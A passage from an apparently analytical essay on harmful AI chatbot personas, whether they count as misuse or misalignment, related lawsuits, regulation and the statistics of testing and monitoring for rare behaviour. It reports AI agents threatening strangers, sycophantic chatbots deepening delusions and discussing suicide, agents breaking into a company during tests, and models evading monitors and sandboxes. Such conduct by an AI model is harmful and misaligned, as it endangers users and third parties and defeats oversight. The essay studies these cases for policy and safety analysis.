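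DeepMind's paper describes structural risk in two ways, which lead to different answers about a drifted persona. Under the first, no person or AI intends the harm, and its cause lasts long enough for people to counteract it. Harm that develops over weeks of conversation might qualify. Under the second, changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Brooks's case almost certainly does not qualify, because a steadier model could have told him in the first week that his discovery was probably nothing.

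There may still be an underlying structural cause. Users tend to rate flattering conversations well, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering might lose customers to one that doesn't. The Uber engineers had a similar worry about looking worse than their rivals. Nobody has shown that this has happened with flattery. If it has, each conversation is a case of misalignment that keeps recurring for a structural reason.

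### When reducing one risk raises the other

The categories also interact. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that work on alignment can make misuse easier. They write about AGI and catastrophes, but add that the same tradeoff might exist in present systems, with less at stake.

They begin with a simple argument from Friederich. A fully aligned AI does what its operators want. Let $A$ be the group whose goals it serves. Nothing then limits how badly the AI may treat people outside $A$, so the members of $A$ can use it against them. If $A$ contains only the man in the chess league, he can use the AI against the stranger from the other club.

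Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this proves a tradeoff. $A$ could include everyone whose interests count morally, leaving nobody out. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a developer might achieve enough to prevent an AI takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. Whether the two risks trade off therefore depends on what developers do.

Their evidence comes from current training methods. They argue that a model without any alignment would be too unpredictable and unhelpful for anyone to carry out a complicated plan with it. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which benefits malicious users along with everyone else. Developers also train models to be harmless, but this can conflict with being helpful, and jailbreaks often exploit the conflict. The same methods let anyone with enough access to a model train it towards bad goals. The inventors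 of "constitutional AI", a variant in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

The distinction between static and dynamic alignment fits personas particularly well. An AI is statically aligned with $A$ if its goals match $A$'s goals now, and dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match when $A$'s change. Dynamic alignment protects better against misalignment, but it also allows longer and more sophisticated misuse. A chatbot that adopts whatever persona its owner writes in the settings file is close to being dynamically aligned with the owner. One that remains the default assistant regardless of the file is closer to being statically aligned with its developer.

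For ordinary users, it matters whether the model follows their words or their purposes. The pirate captain's agent followed the words about never backing down. A model that understood the man's purpose would have joked with the members and written politely to the stranger. Better understanding of users would have prevented this harm, but it would also have made the agent more useful to an owner who really did want to frighten people, so the tradeoff still applies when the user is malicious.

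Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a possible exception in robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile input. Robustness doesn't give the model new goals, so it doesn't open as direct a route to misuse. Activation capping looks like a modest example. But a perfectly robust system would be impossible to redirect, which would be dangerous if its original goals were bad. A milder problem would be chatbots playing harmless characters badly, which Lu and colleagues' tests for lost abilities didn't measure.

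Some measures outside the model might reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing competitive races, requiring independent assessments before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. They examined only a few training methods and describe their conclusion as speculative. An experiment could test part of it on personas. Researchers would train a model in stages to follow settings files more closely, then count both the harm that malicious owners achieve and the harm that occurs when owners did not want any.

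### Two questions about the user

If several parties contribute to a harmful character, it helps to consider each one separately. For the user, the two questions are whether they wanted the harm and whether they asked for the harmful act. The table applies both questions to the three routes. The table is the author's own analysis and isn't taken from the works above.

| Route and case | Did the user want the harm? | Did the user ask for the harmful act? | Closest label |
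|---|---|---|---|
| Requested: a jailbreak that assigns an extremist character and asks for an extremist's advice | Very likely | Yes | Misuse |
| Requested: Copilot as SupremacyAGI | Probably not | No, only for the character | Misalignment |
| Configured: the pirate captain | No | No | Misalignment |
| Configured: the agent that attacked Shambaugh | Unknown | Not according to its owner | Misalignment if the owner is telling the truth, otherwise probably misuse |
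| Drifted: Allan Brooks | No | No | Misalignment, with some mistakes |

Answering "no" to both questions rules out misuse but doesn't establish misalignment, which also depends on whether the model could have recognised the harm from the information it had. In the pirate captain case, the agent's context showed that it was writing to a stranger about his employer. If the man had told it that everyone on the mailing list knew it was a joke, the threat would have been closer to a mistake than to misalignment.

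How a character arose doesn't alone settle whether it counts as misuse or misalignment, since requested and configured characters can be either. Drifted characters are more uniform, because when a user deliberately steers a long conversation towards harm, that counts as a request made gradually, not as drift.

Mixed answers are possible too. An owner might give an agent a vicious character in its settings file, hoping it will attack someone, but deliberately never order an attack. He wanted the harm without asking for it, which would be misuse under DeepMind's broader wording. In the reverse case, someone tells an agent to scare off a persistent salesman, expecting a funny draft to show to friends, and the agent sends a real threat. The user asked for the act but didn't want the harm, and the model should probably have checked before sending the email. DeepMind's advice to combine safeguards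 works well here, because requiring confirmation before sending would catch both the user's carelessness and the model's readiness to threaten people.

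## Who is held responsible

A developer can combine safeguards without deciding whose fault a harm was, but someone who wants compensation has to name a defendant. The obvious candidates are the developer that trained the model and the user who brought out the character. There may also be a deployer, a business that builds a product on a model. If the pirate captain appeared in a small company's email service, built on a model rented from a larger company, the small company would be the deployer.

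How people classify the harm affects what they expect each party to have done. The table also has a row for careless use.

| Classification | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Train the model to refuse, watch for offenders and close their accounts | Vet customers and enforce the developer's rules | Don't ask for the harm |
| Misalignment | Find and correct the tendency in the model | Limit what the agent can do without approval | Report bad behaviour |
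| Careless use | Warn users and choose safe default settings | Require confirmation before risky actions | Check what the character does, especially to strangers |

Courts don't use these labels the way safety frameworks do. A negligence claim depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and a product liability claim on whether a product was defective. "Misuse" is also broader in product law, where it means using a product in a way its maker didn't intend, with or without malice. Opening a paint tin with a screwdriver counts. But manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, so misuse excuses a company less often in court than in a safety framework.

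### Usage policies, bans and monitoring

A developer's usage policy lists what users may not do with its models. OpenAI relied on its policy when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI's court filing cites terms that require users to follow policies against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also cited a provision in which users agree not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth.

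Most victims of a drifted persona would have broken that provision. Allan Brooks broke no rule by asking ChatGPT about pi, but he arguably broke this one when he believed what it told him about his mathematics. Such a rule may help a company in court, but it can't protect a user who doesn't realise that the chatbot is misleading him.

The man in the chess league had no forbidden purpose either. A policy against harassment would presumably cover the threat, but he would only learn that his agent had broken it when the stranger complained. The developer could then close his account. That would stop this captain and teach the man a lesson, but it would do nothing about the next owner who writes a similar settings file for fun.

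Bans are more useful once a user has become a known danger, and they don't require knowing what he intends. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit over a man who allegedly stalked the plaintiff with ChatGPT's encouragement. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, but a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day and decided that the suspension was a mistake. Police arrested the man the following January. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and it is hard to say what such a person intends.

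Monitoring can detect a user in trouble who has no malicious intent, and it allegedly did so in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the parents' claim that OpenAI's system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. If that is right, the company had plenty of warning, and the difficulty was deciding how to respond. Closing a suicidal teenager's account would treat him as an offender and might leave him with one fewer place to turn. It would be better to change how the chatbot responds or to bring in a person. Thubron reports that after the lawsuit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18.

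### The misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents sued that August. They allege that the conversations became friendlier, he began to confide in the chatbot, and it later discussed methods of suicide and helped him plan his death. Their complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". By their account, the chatbot gradually changed from a homework helper into a harmful confidant, which would make this a drifted persona.

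OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* identifies the court as the California Superior Court in San Francisco. In the passage on misuse, which Futurism quotes most fully, OpenAI says that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", the harm was due, in whole or in part, to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

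The conditional opening matters because defendants routinely list every defence they might want later, since they can lose the right to raise any they leave out. OpenAI mainly argued that ChatGPT hadn't caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years. No court has tested these claims or the parents' allegations, and the two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a chatbot could recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between.

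Some of the kinds of use on OpenAI's list are better defences than others. Under California's standard jury instruction on product misuse, the company must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Breaking the terms of service doesn't meet that standard. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that the company foresaw such use, which makes "unauthorized use" and "unforeseeable use" awkward to argue together. According to Thubron, the parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, went further and said that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

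Even if a jury rejects the misuse defence, it can reduce the damages by the share of fault it assigns to the user. OpenAI's argument about its terms could have more effect here than on the misuse defence. The company says Raine asked for material that its rules forbade, so it has a better argument against him than it would against Brooks, whose questions were innocent. But California law judges a minor by what a reasonably careful person of the same age would have done, and a 16-year-old in distress may not have thought much about the terms of service.

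The parents also argue for strict liability, which doesn't require them to show that OpenAI was careless. They claim that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). The user's intent isn't part of that test, although his actions may still affect the damages.

The case has not reached a verdict, and no reported ruling decides whether Raine misused ChatGPT. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). They now proceed together in San Francisco. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* alongside *Brooks v. OpenAI*, Allan Brooks's suit. The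 coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o, an older model, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs. More of the chat transcripts may become public, because OpenAI said in December 2025 that the Raine family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. The full transcripts would help show whether ChatGPT's character changed over those months.

Some newer claims leave less room to blame the user. Lawyers for Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). If they can prove that he didn't ask for such conversations, OpenAI would have little basis for a misuse defence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general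 also sued OpenAI in October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases.

Another recent suit is about which of a model's rules users should be able to override. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died after allegedly following a plan from ChatGPT to come off her medication. Her family's argument, described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, relies on OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. Under the rulebook, users can't override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family says this shows that OpenAI knew how to build a firmer safeguard and chose not to. The same argument could apply to personas, since a developer that lets users change a chatbot's manner also decides which limits stay in place when they do. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI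 had not yet answered them in court when the article appeared.

The same conversations can also raise different questions of responsibility for different victims. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate already had a case under way in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. The ruling let both cases continue but didn't decide whether OpenAI was to blame. OpenAI can respond to the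 mother's estate by blaming her son, but in the son's case it would have to blame the person whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly encouraged.

The misuse label fits best when someone used a chatbot to prepare a crime. Survivors and families of victims have sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company denies liability for the criminal use of factual information and also denies that ChatGPT is a product. In November 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Winning that case wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI against someone like Brooks, who committed no crime and was himself harmed.

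### User-made characters in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters such as celebrities, therapists and fictional heroes. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

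In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida mostly denied the company's request to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a court must treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the order contains no findings about what the chatbot did to Setzer.

One of those allegations bears directly on who is responsible for a character. Users of the app can create their own characters by entering a name, a description and a definition. The complaint alleged that these inputs influence a character but that it relies "primarily" on the company's programming and training data. If so, the company supplies most of the behaviour even of characters that users write. This seems plausible when the description is short, but less so when it is long and detailed. The order's statement of facts leaves open who created the Daenerys character, and the judge's reasoning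 on product liability and duty did not depend on it.

On product liability, the judge separated the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and judges have rejected claims that a video game or a book inspired someone to do harm. But this judge allowed claims based on defects in the app. The alleged defects included having no age checks, no way to report problems, no way for users to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed to use human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) compares this reasoning to that in lawsuits over addictive social media, where plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling and default settings.

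A persona is hard to place on either side of this division between design and content. The mannerisms that made Daenerys seem human counted as design, while what she told Setzer about sex and suicide looks more like content. Yet a language model produces both in the same way, one piece of text at a time. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line "illusory", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that the First Amendment protects design choices as expression. He has a point about characters, but a court can describe a defect such as a missing age check without quoting any conversation.

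Under Florida negligence law, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty of care if they can control that risk. The judge held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test, since the defendants released the app to the public and allegedly knew of its dangers. A user who writes a character might also owe a duty under this test, but the company would still owe its own.

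The order also allowed claims against Google, which had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google's computing services were essential to the product. The judge accepted that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Goldman worries that any company offering a model could then be strictly liable for other people's apps, and that developers would respond by offering only their own products. The order is narrower than that, because Garcia's claim would have failed if she had alleged only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. A component maker is liable only if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that only rents out a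 general-purpose model could argue that neither condition applies.

The case never went to trial. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and other suits on undisclosed terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The judge then dismissed the case (Mealey's, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies*, 2026). The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Other courts may find the 2025 order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

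### Foreseeable misuse in European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including AI systems. The definition doesn't require malice. Giving an email agent a quarrelsome character would very likely qualify, as would confiding in a chatbot sold for homework.

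The definition matters mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their providers will have to evaluate the risks of such misuse and take measures against them, but those duties don't yet apply. An ordinary chatbot or a chess league's email agent generally wouldn't be high-risk. The man himself would have few duties under the Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

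The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more likely to affect these cases. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. This could greatly help a claimant who can't examine the model.

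The user's conduct is considered at a later stage, and its effect depends on who was hurt. If the injured person was partly at fault, the court can reduce or remove the company's liability. If a third party contributed, the company remains fully liable to the victim, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that third party. So if the pirate captain's threat resulted from a defect in the agent, the owner's carelessness wouldn't reduce the stranger's claim against the company.

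The stranger might still get nothing. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and loss of property or data. It doesn't cover a fright or a damaged reputation, so it wouldn't help the stranger, or a European attacked in an agent's blog post as Scott Shambaugh was, if those were the only harms. A European who had a breakdown after months of delusional conversations would have a better chance of compensation.

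China's rules for AI services that imitate human personality took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator had published a draft for comment in December 2025, covering services that simulate a person's traits, thinking and communication style and interact with users emotionally. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme distress or addiction. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide.

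Under that draft, a provider's duty to intervene depended on the user's condition, not the user's intent. Someone who asked for an obsessive lover as a joke and later came to depend on it would have been entitled to the same protection as someone who never asked for a character. This rule works well for drifted personas and companion apps. It works less well for a configured agent, since a provider could watch the owner's emotional state closely and never notice that the agent was threatening someone else.

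### When an agent's owner is to blame

The case for holding users responsible is strongest for owners of configured agents. The man in the chess league chose the character, connected it to his email and could have switched it off at any time. He also knew that strangers weren't in on the joke. Economists who study accident law often recommend placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and here that may well be the owner. If he is never liable for what his agent does, he has little reason to check on it.

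An owner who runs an agent on his own computer also takes on much of a deployer's role. He picks the model, writes its standing instructions and decides which accounts it can use. The owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had told it to answer comments without asking first. A business that gave a new employee the same instructions would find it hard to deny responsibility for what the employee wrote.

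An old rule of thumb from American negligence law helps to show what each party owes. A precaution is worth taking, and leaving it out is careless, if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Judge Learned Hand proposed the formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. For the man in the chess league, $B$ might be the minute it takes to approve the agent's first message to any stranger. That is so small that even a remote chance of a serious threat could justify it.

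But the owner has little idea what $P$ is. He knows what he wrote in the settings file, and most people would expect it to produce rude jokes. The developer can run thousands of such files and measure how often the agent starts threatening people, so it is better placed to know that the precaution is needed. It can also make approval the default for everyone. Both can be careless, the developer by shipping an agent that contacts strangers unsupervised and the owner by switching off or ignoring a warning. An owner who never received a warning is much less to blame.

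Another practical problem with holding only owners responsible is that victims may be unable to find them. The owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh is still anonymous. Other owners will have too little money to pay for serious harm. These are reasons to keep the developer or deployer liable too, although it may also be hard to hold anyone else responsible when a free model runs on a private computer.

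The argument is weaker for someone who only talks to a chatbot. A person who requests a character for fun usually exposes nobody else to it. Brooks had not chosen a character or given one any power to act. He had some control because he could close the chat window, but the chatbot was persuading him not to.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore can't escape liability by calling an incident misalignment, and neither can an agent's owner. Either can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or argue that someone else, including the other, was at fault.

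New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves the same argument open. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade, large developers can still blame someone or something else for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. Developers must report such incidents, but the Act gives victims no right to sue over violations. It leaves their rights under other laws intact, so a New Yorker harmed by a chatbot's persona would still have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability. How those laws will divide the blame between companies and users is uncertain, and a lawyer in Crowell's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* said that this type of litigation "has not been tested".

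## Setting thresholds for rare behaviour at large scale

A developer that tests thousands of settings files still has to decide how many threats to strangers are too many. Safety frameworks don't help much with this, because most of their thresholds set the level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards, and harmful characters are more a matter of propensity.

Both affect how many incidents a developer should expect. If people hold $N$ conversations with a model each day, the expected number of harmful incidents is

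$$E = N \times p \times q$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model attempts the harm in a given conversation and $q$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

For misuse, it makes sense to concentrate on $q$. Someone who wants a biological weapon will keep rephrasing the request, so a cautious developer assumes that the model will eventually try to help and asks whether its help would be any good. With the pirate captain, however, $q$ is close to 1 because any current chatbot can write a frightening email. A capability test therefore can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, because they differ in $p$.

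OpenAI's capability tests deliberately leave out $p$. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI approximates the most an adversary could get from a model by testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the highest settings and the best available tools. This is sensible preparation for a determined attacker, but it also removes most of the difference between the default assistant and a harmful character, because they differ mainly in what they are willing to do.

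### What triggers safeguards at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of the framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. The table shows what each High level requires and a rule for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI still treats as a research topic.

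| Capability | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| High biological and chemical | Before external deployment | None specified |
| High cybersecurity | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| High AI self-improvement | None specified (security controls only) | None specified (security controls only) |
| Long-range autonomy, with any High or Critical capability | No additional rule | A separate misalignment safeguards report |

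A model has High cyber capability if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI worries that such a model, if it can also act on its own for long periods, might get past the sandboxes and monitors around it. That would make every other risk harder to control, so OpenAI applies the misalignment safeguards to large-scale use inside the company.

But the people who bring out harmful characters are mostly outside the company, and for outside use the cyber rule requires only safeguards against misuse. Suppose someone gives a highly capable agent a vengeful personality as a joke, and the agent breaks into a rival chess club's website. Safeguards aimed at malicious users might not prevent this, although OpenAI notes that some of them, such as resistance to jailbreaks, can also limit a misaligned model.

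The rule for long-range autonomy partly closes this gap. It covers models that can, without human direction, carry out a long series of actions leading to severe harm, and it applies wherever OpenAI deploys them. An appendix on misaligned models also covers severe harm that a model causes autonomously because of "subversion by an adversary". A personality file written as a joke would hardly count as such subversion, but the wording suggests that OpenAI would apply these safeguards to some behaviour that begins with a user's input.

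OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, excludes nearly all harmful characters. The company also tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. People could already write threatening emails in 2021, and a delusion that develops over weeks leaves time to intervene. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers less severe harms that fall outside this framework.

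The 2025 version also dropped persuasion, which the first version had tracked. OpenAI argues that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions and that the risks don't meet its criteria for severe harm. It deals with them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond to some of these problems but thought OpenAI was still responsible too.

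The objection is reasonable, especially for drifted personas, which do much of their harm through persuasion. But restoring the old threshold might not have helped Allan Brooks. Its Critical level covered content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, whereas ChatGPT only had to convince one man who was already excited about his idea. A model could fall well below that level and still mislead thousands of people by flattering them for long enough.

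Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misalignment inside the company but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also criticized the framework for not specifying a level of assurance. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Without a number, that phrase could allow one failure in a thousand conversations or require fewer than one in a billion.

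### Newer tiers and the promised rewrite

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It uses a much lower benchmark for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The upper two cyber tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels of the older framework.

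Loss of control is the category most relevant to harmful characters. It includes autonomous conduct that "would constitute a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. The pirate captain told a stranger to drop his complaint or his employer would hear about it, which is fairly close to extortion. But one threat is far below the benchmark for severe harm, and ten thousand threats, each made by a different agent to a different person, are not obviously a single incident.

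The loss-of-control tiers also describe ability. A model in the first tier is worse than an expert at complex tasks and behaves deceptively only in narrow situations where a prompt strongly pushes it to. In the second, it can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the third, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it has escaped human control. The deception in the first tier comes closest to an induced persona, but none of the tiers includes a limit on how often a model may behave this way. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for those on self-improvement.

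The fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better here than testing beforehand. This is partly right for drifted personas, since only real conversations show how often they occur, but tests with simulated users can reveal some of the problem before release, as Lu and colleagues found. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, which don't fit well with the case of a chatbot that slowly misleads one lonely user.

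The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it treats manipulation as a form of misuse and covers only harm on a severe scale. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction and to do AI research. If a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic would have had to argue that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. An ability triggers this requirement too, even though the danger is what the model might choose to do.

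OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI considers the original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version of its framework by mid-November 2026. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical cyber level. It linked to the 2025 framework, in which OpenAI had said it expected to update the rules before any of its models became this capable. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI was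 still using the old levels in November, when it rated its new hacking model Critical, up from High for the previous one (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

OpenAI's practices have changed faster than its published thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use and then to the public, and says that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. That is evidence about propensity, so revised thresholds could include a limit on how often a model may misbehave. It is difficult to choose such a limit and to show that a model meets it.

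### What one in a million means

Suppose a model threatens a stranger in one conversation in a million, and people hold 10 million conversations with it each day. On average, it will make 10 threats a day, or about 3,650 a year, even though almost any user would find it safe.

A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one incident. If $n$ agents each have a chance $p$ of causing one, and what one agent does tells us nothing about the others, then

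$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

If each of a million agents independently has a one-in-a-million chance of behaving harmfully, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63%. With 10 million agents it is 99.995%, so the developer should plan for what happens after an incident.

Testing for such a low rate is hard. If a test of $n$ independent conversations finds no threat, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$ once a model with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test:

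$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For one in a million, that requires about 3 million clean trials. The table shows how this number grows as the developer sets a stricter threshold, again assuming 10 million conversations a day.

| Incidents the developer will accept | Highest rate per conversation | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
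| 10 a day | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 a month | 1 in 300 million | 900 million |

If a model misbehaves once during a test for a limit of one in a million, the number of trials needed rises from about 3 million to 4.7 million. A model that only just meets the limit would have a 95% chance of failing the original test by misbehaving at least once in 3 million trials. A model ten times safer than required would pass about 74% of the time. Developers therefore need either many more trials or a model comfortably below the limit.

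Most tests of harmful characters cover far fewer conversations than a widely used system handles in a day. If a test of 1,000 conversations finds no incidents, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but that could still mean 30,000 incidents a day at 10 million conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues reported a rate of severe reality distortion for Claude that would produce about 7,600 cases in 10 million conversations. At that rate, a test of 1,000 conversations would find no cases 47% of the time.

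Those trials also have to be graded. If an automated grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations, 3 million trials produce about 300 false alarms for people to check. A grader that misses half the real threats would double the number of trials needed.

The same arithmetic applies to monitoring after release. A monitor with that false alarm rate would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations a day to catch at most 10 real threats. eWeek reports that under its August changes, OpenAI halts an internal process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Such checks seem manageable for a company's own experiments, but checking a thousand private conversations a day would raise privacy and staffing problems. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing costs of the activity it covers, according to The Next Web.

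A reported rate should also specify its unit, such as per email or per year. Suppose the chess league's agent sends 20 emails a day, and each email has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a threat. The owner has about a 0.7% chance of his agent sending a threat in a year, which he might accept. If 100,000 people run similar agents, the agents will together send about 730 threats a year. A developer could make the same agent look safer by reporting the rate per sentence, or more dangerous by reporting it per year of use.

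### Shared prompts and copied files

The calculation of the probability of at least one incident assumes the agents are independent, but they often aren't. People copy prompts that amuse them, as they did with SupremacyAGI, and an owner who wants a witty agent may download a popular personality file instead of writing one. If the file contains a dangerous line, every agent that uses it has the same line.

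Suppose, as an extreme example, that a million agents use only 100 different files, with 10,000 agents on each. Each file has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, and a bad file makes every agent using it threaten someone. The expected number of threats is still one, as it was when the agents were independent. But the chance of at least one threat falls from 63% to 0.01%, and if a file is bad, 10,000 people receive threats at once.

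The developer might prefer this arrangement for ordinary harms, because one bad file is much easier to deal with than 10,000 unrelated incidents. The arrangement is worse for severe harms, because 10,000 agents that become hostile at the same time could overwhelm a monitoring team or interfere with a service that could easily cope with one hostile agent.

Copying also makes tests less informative. Suppose a developer runs 3 million trials by using each of 3,000 files 1,000 times. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent trials that these are worth:

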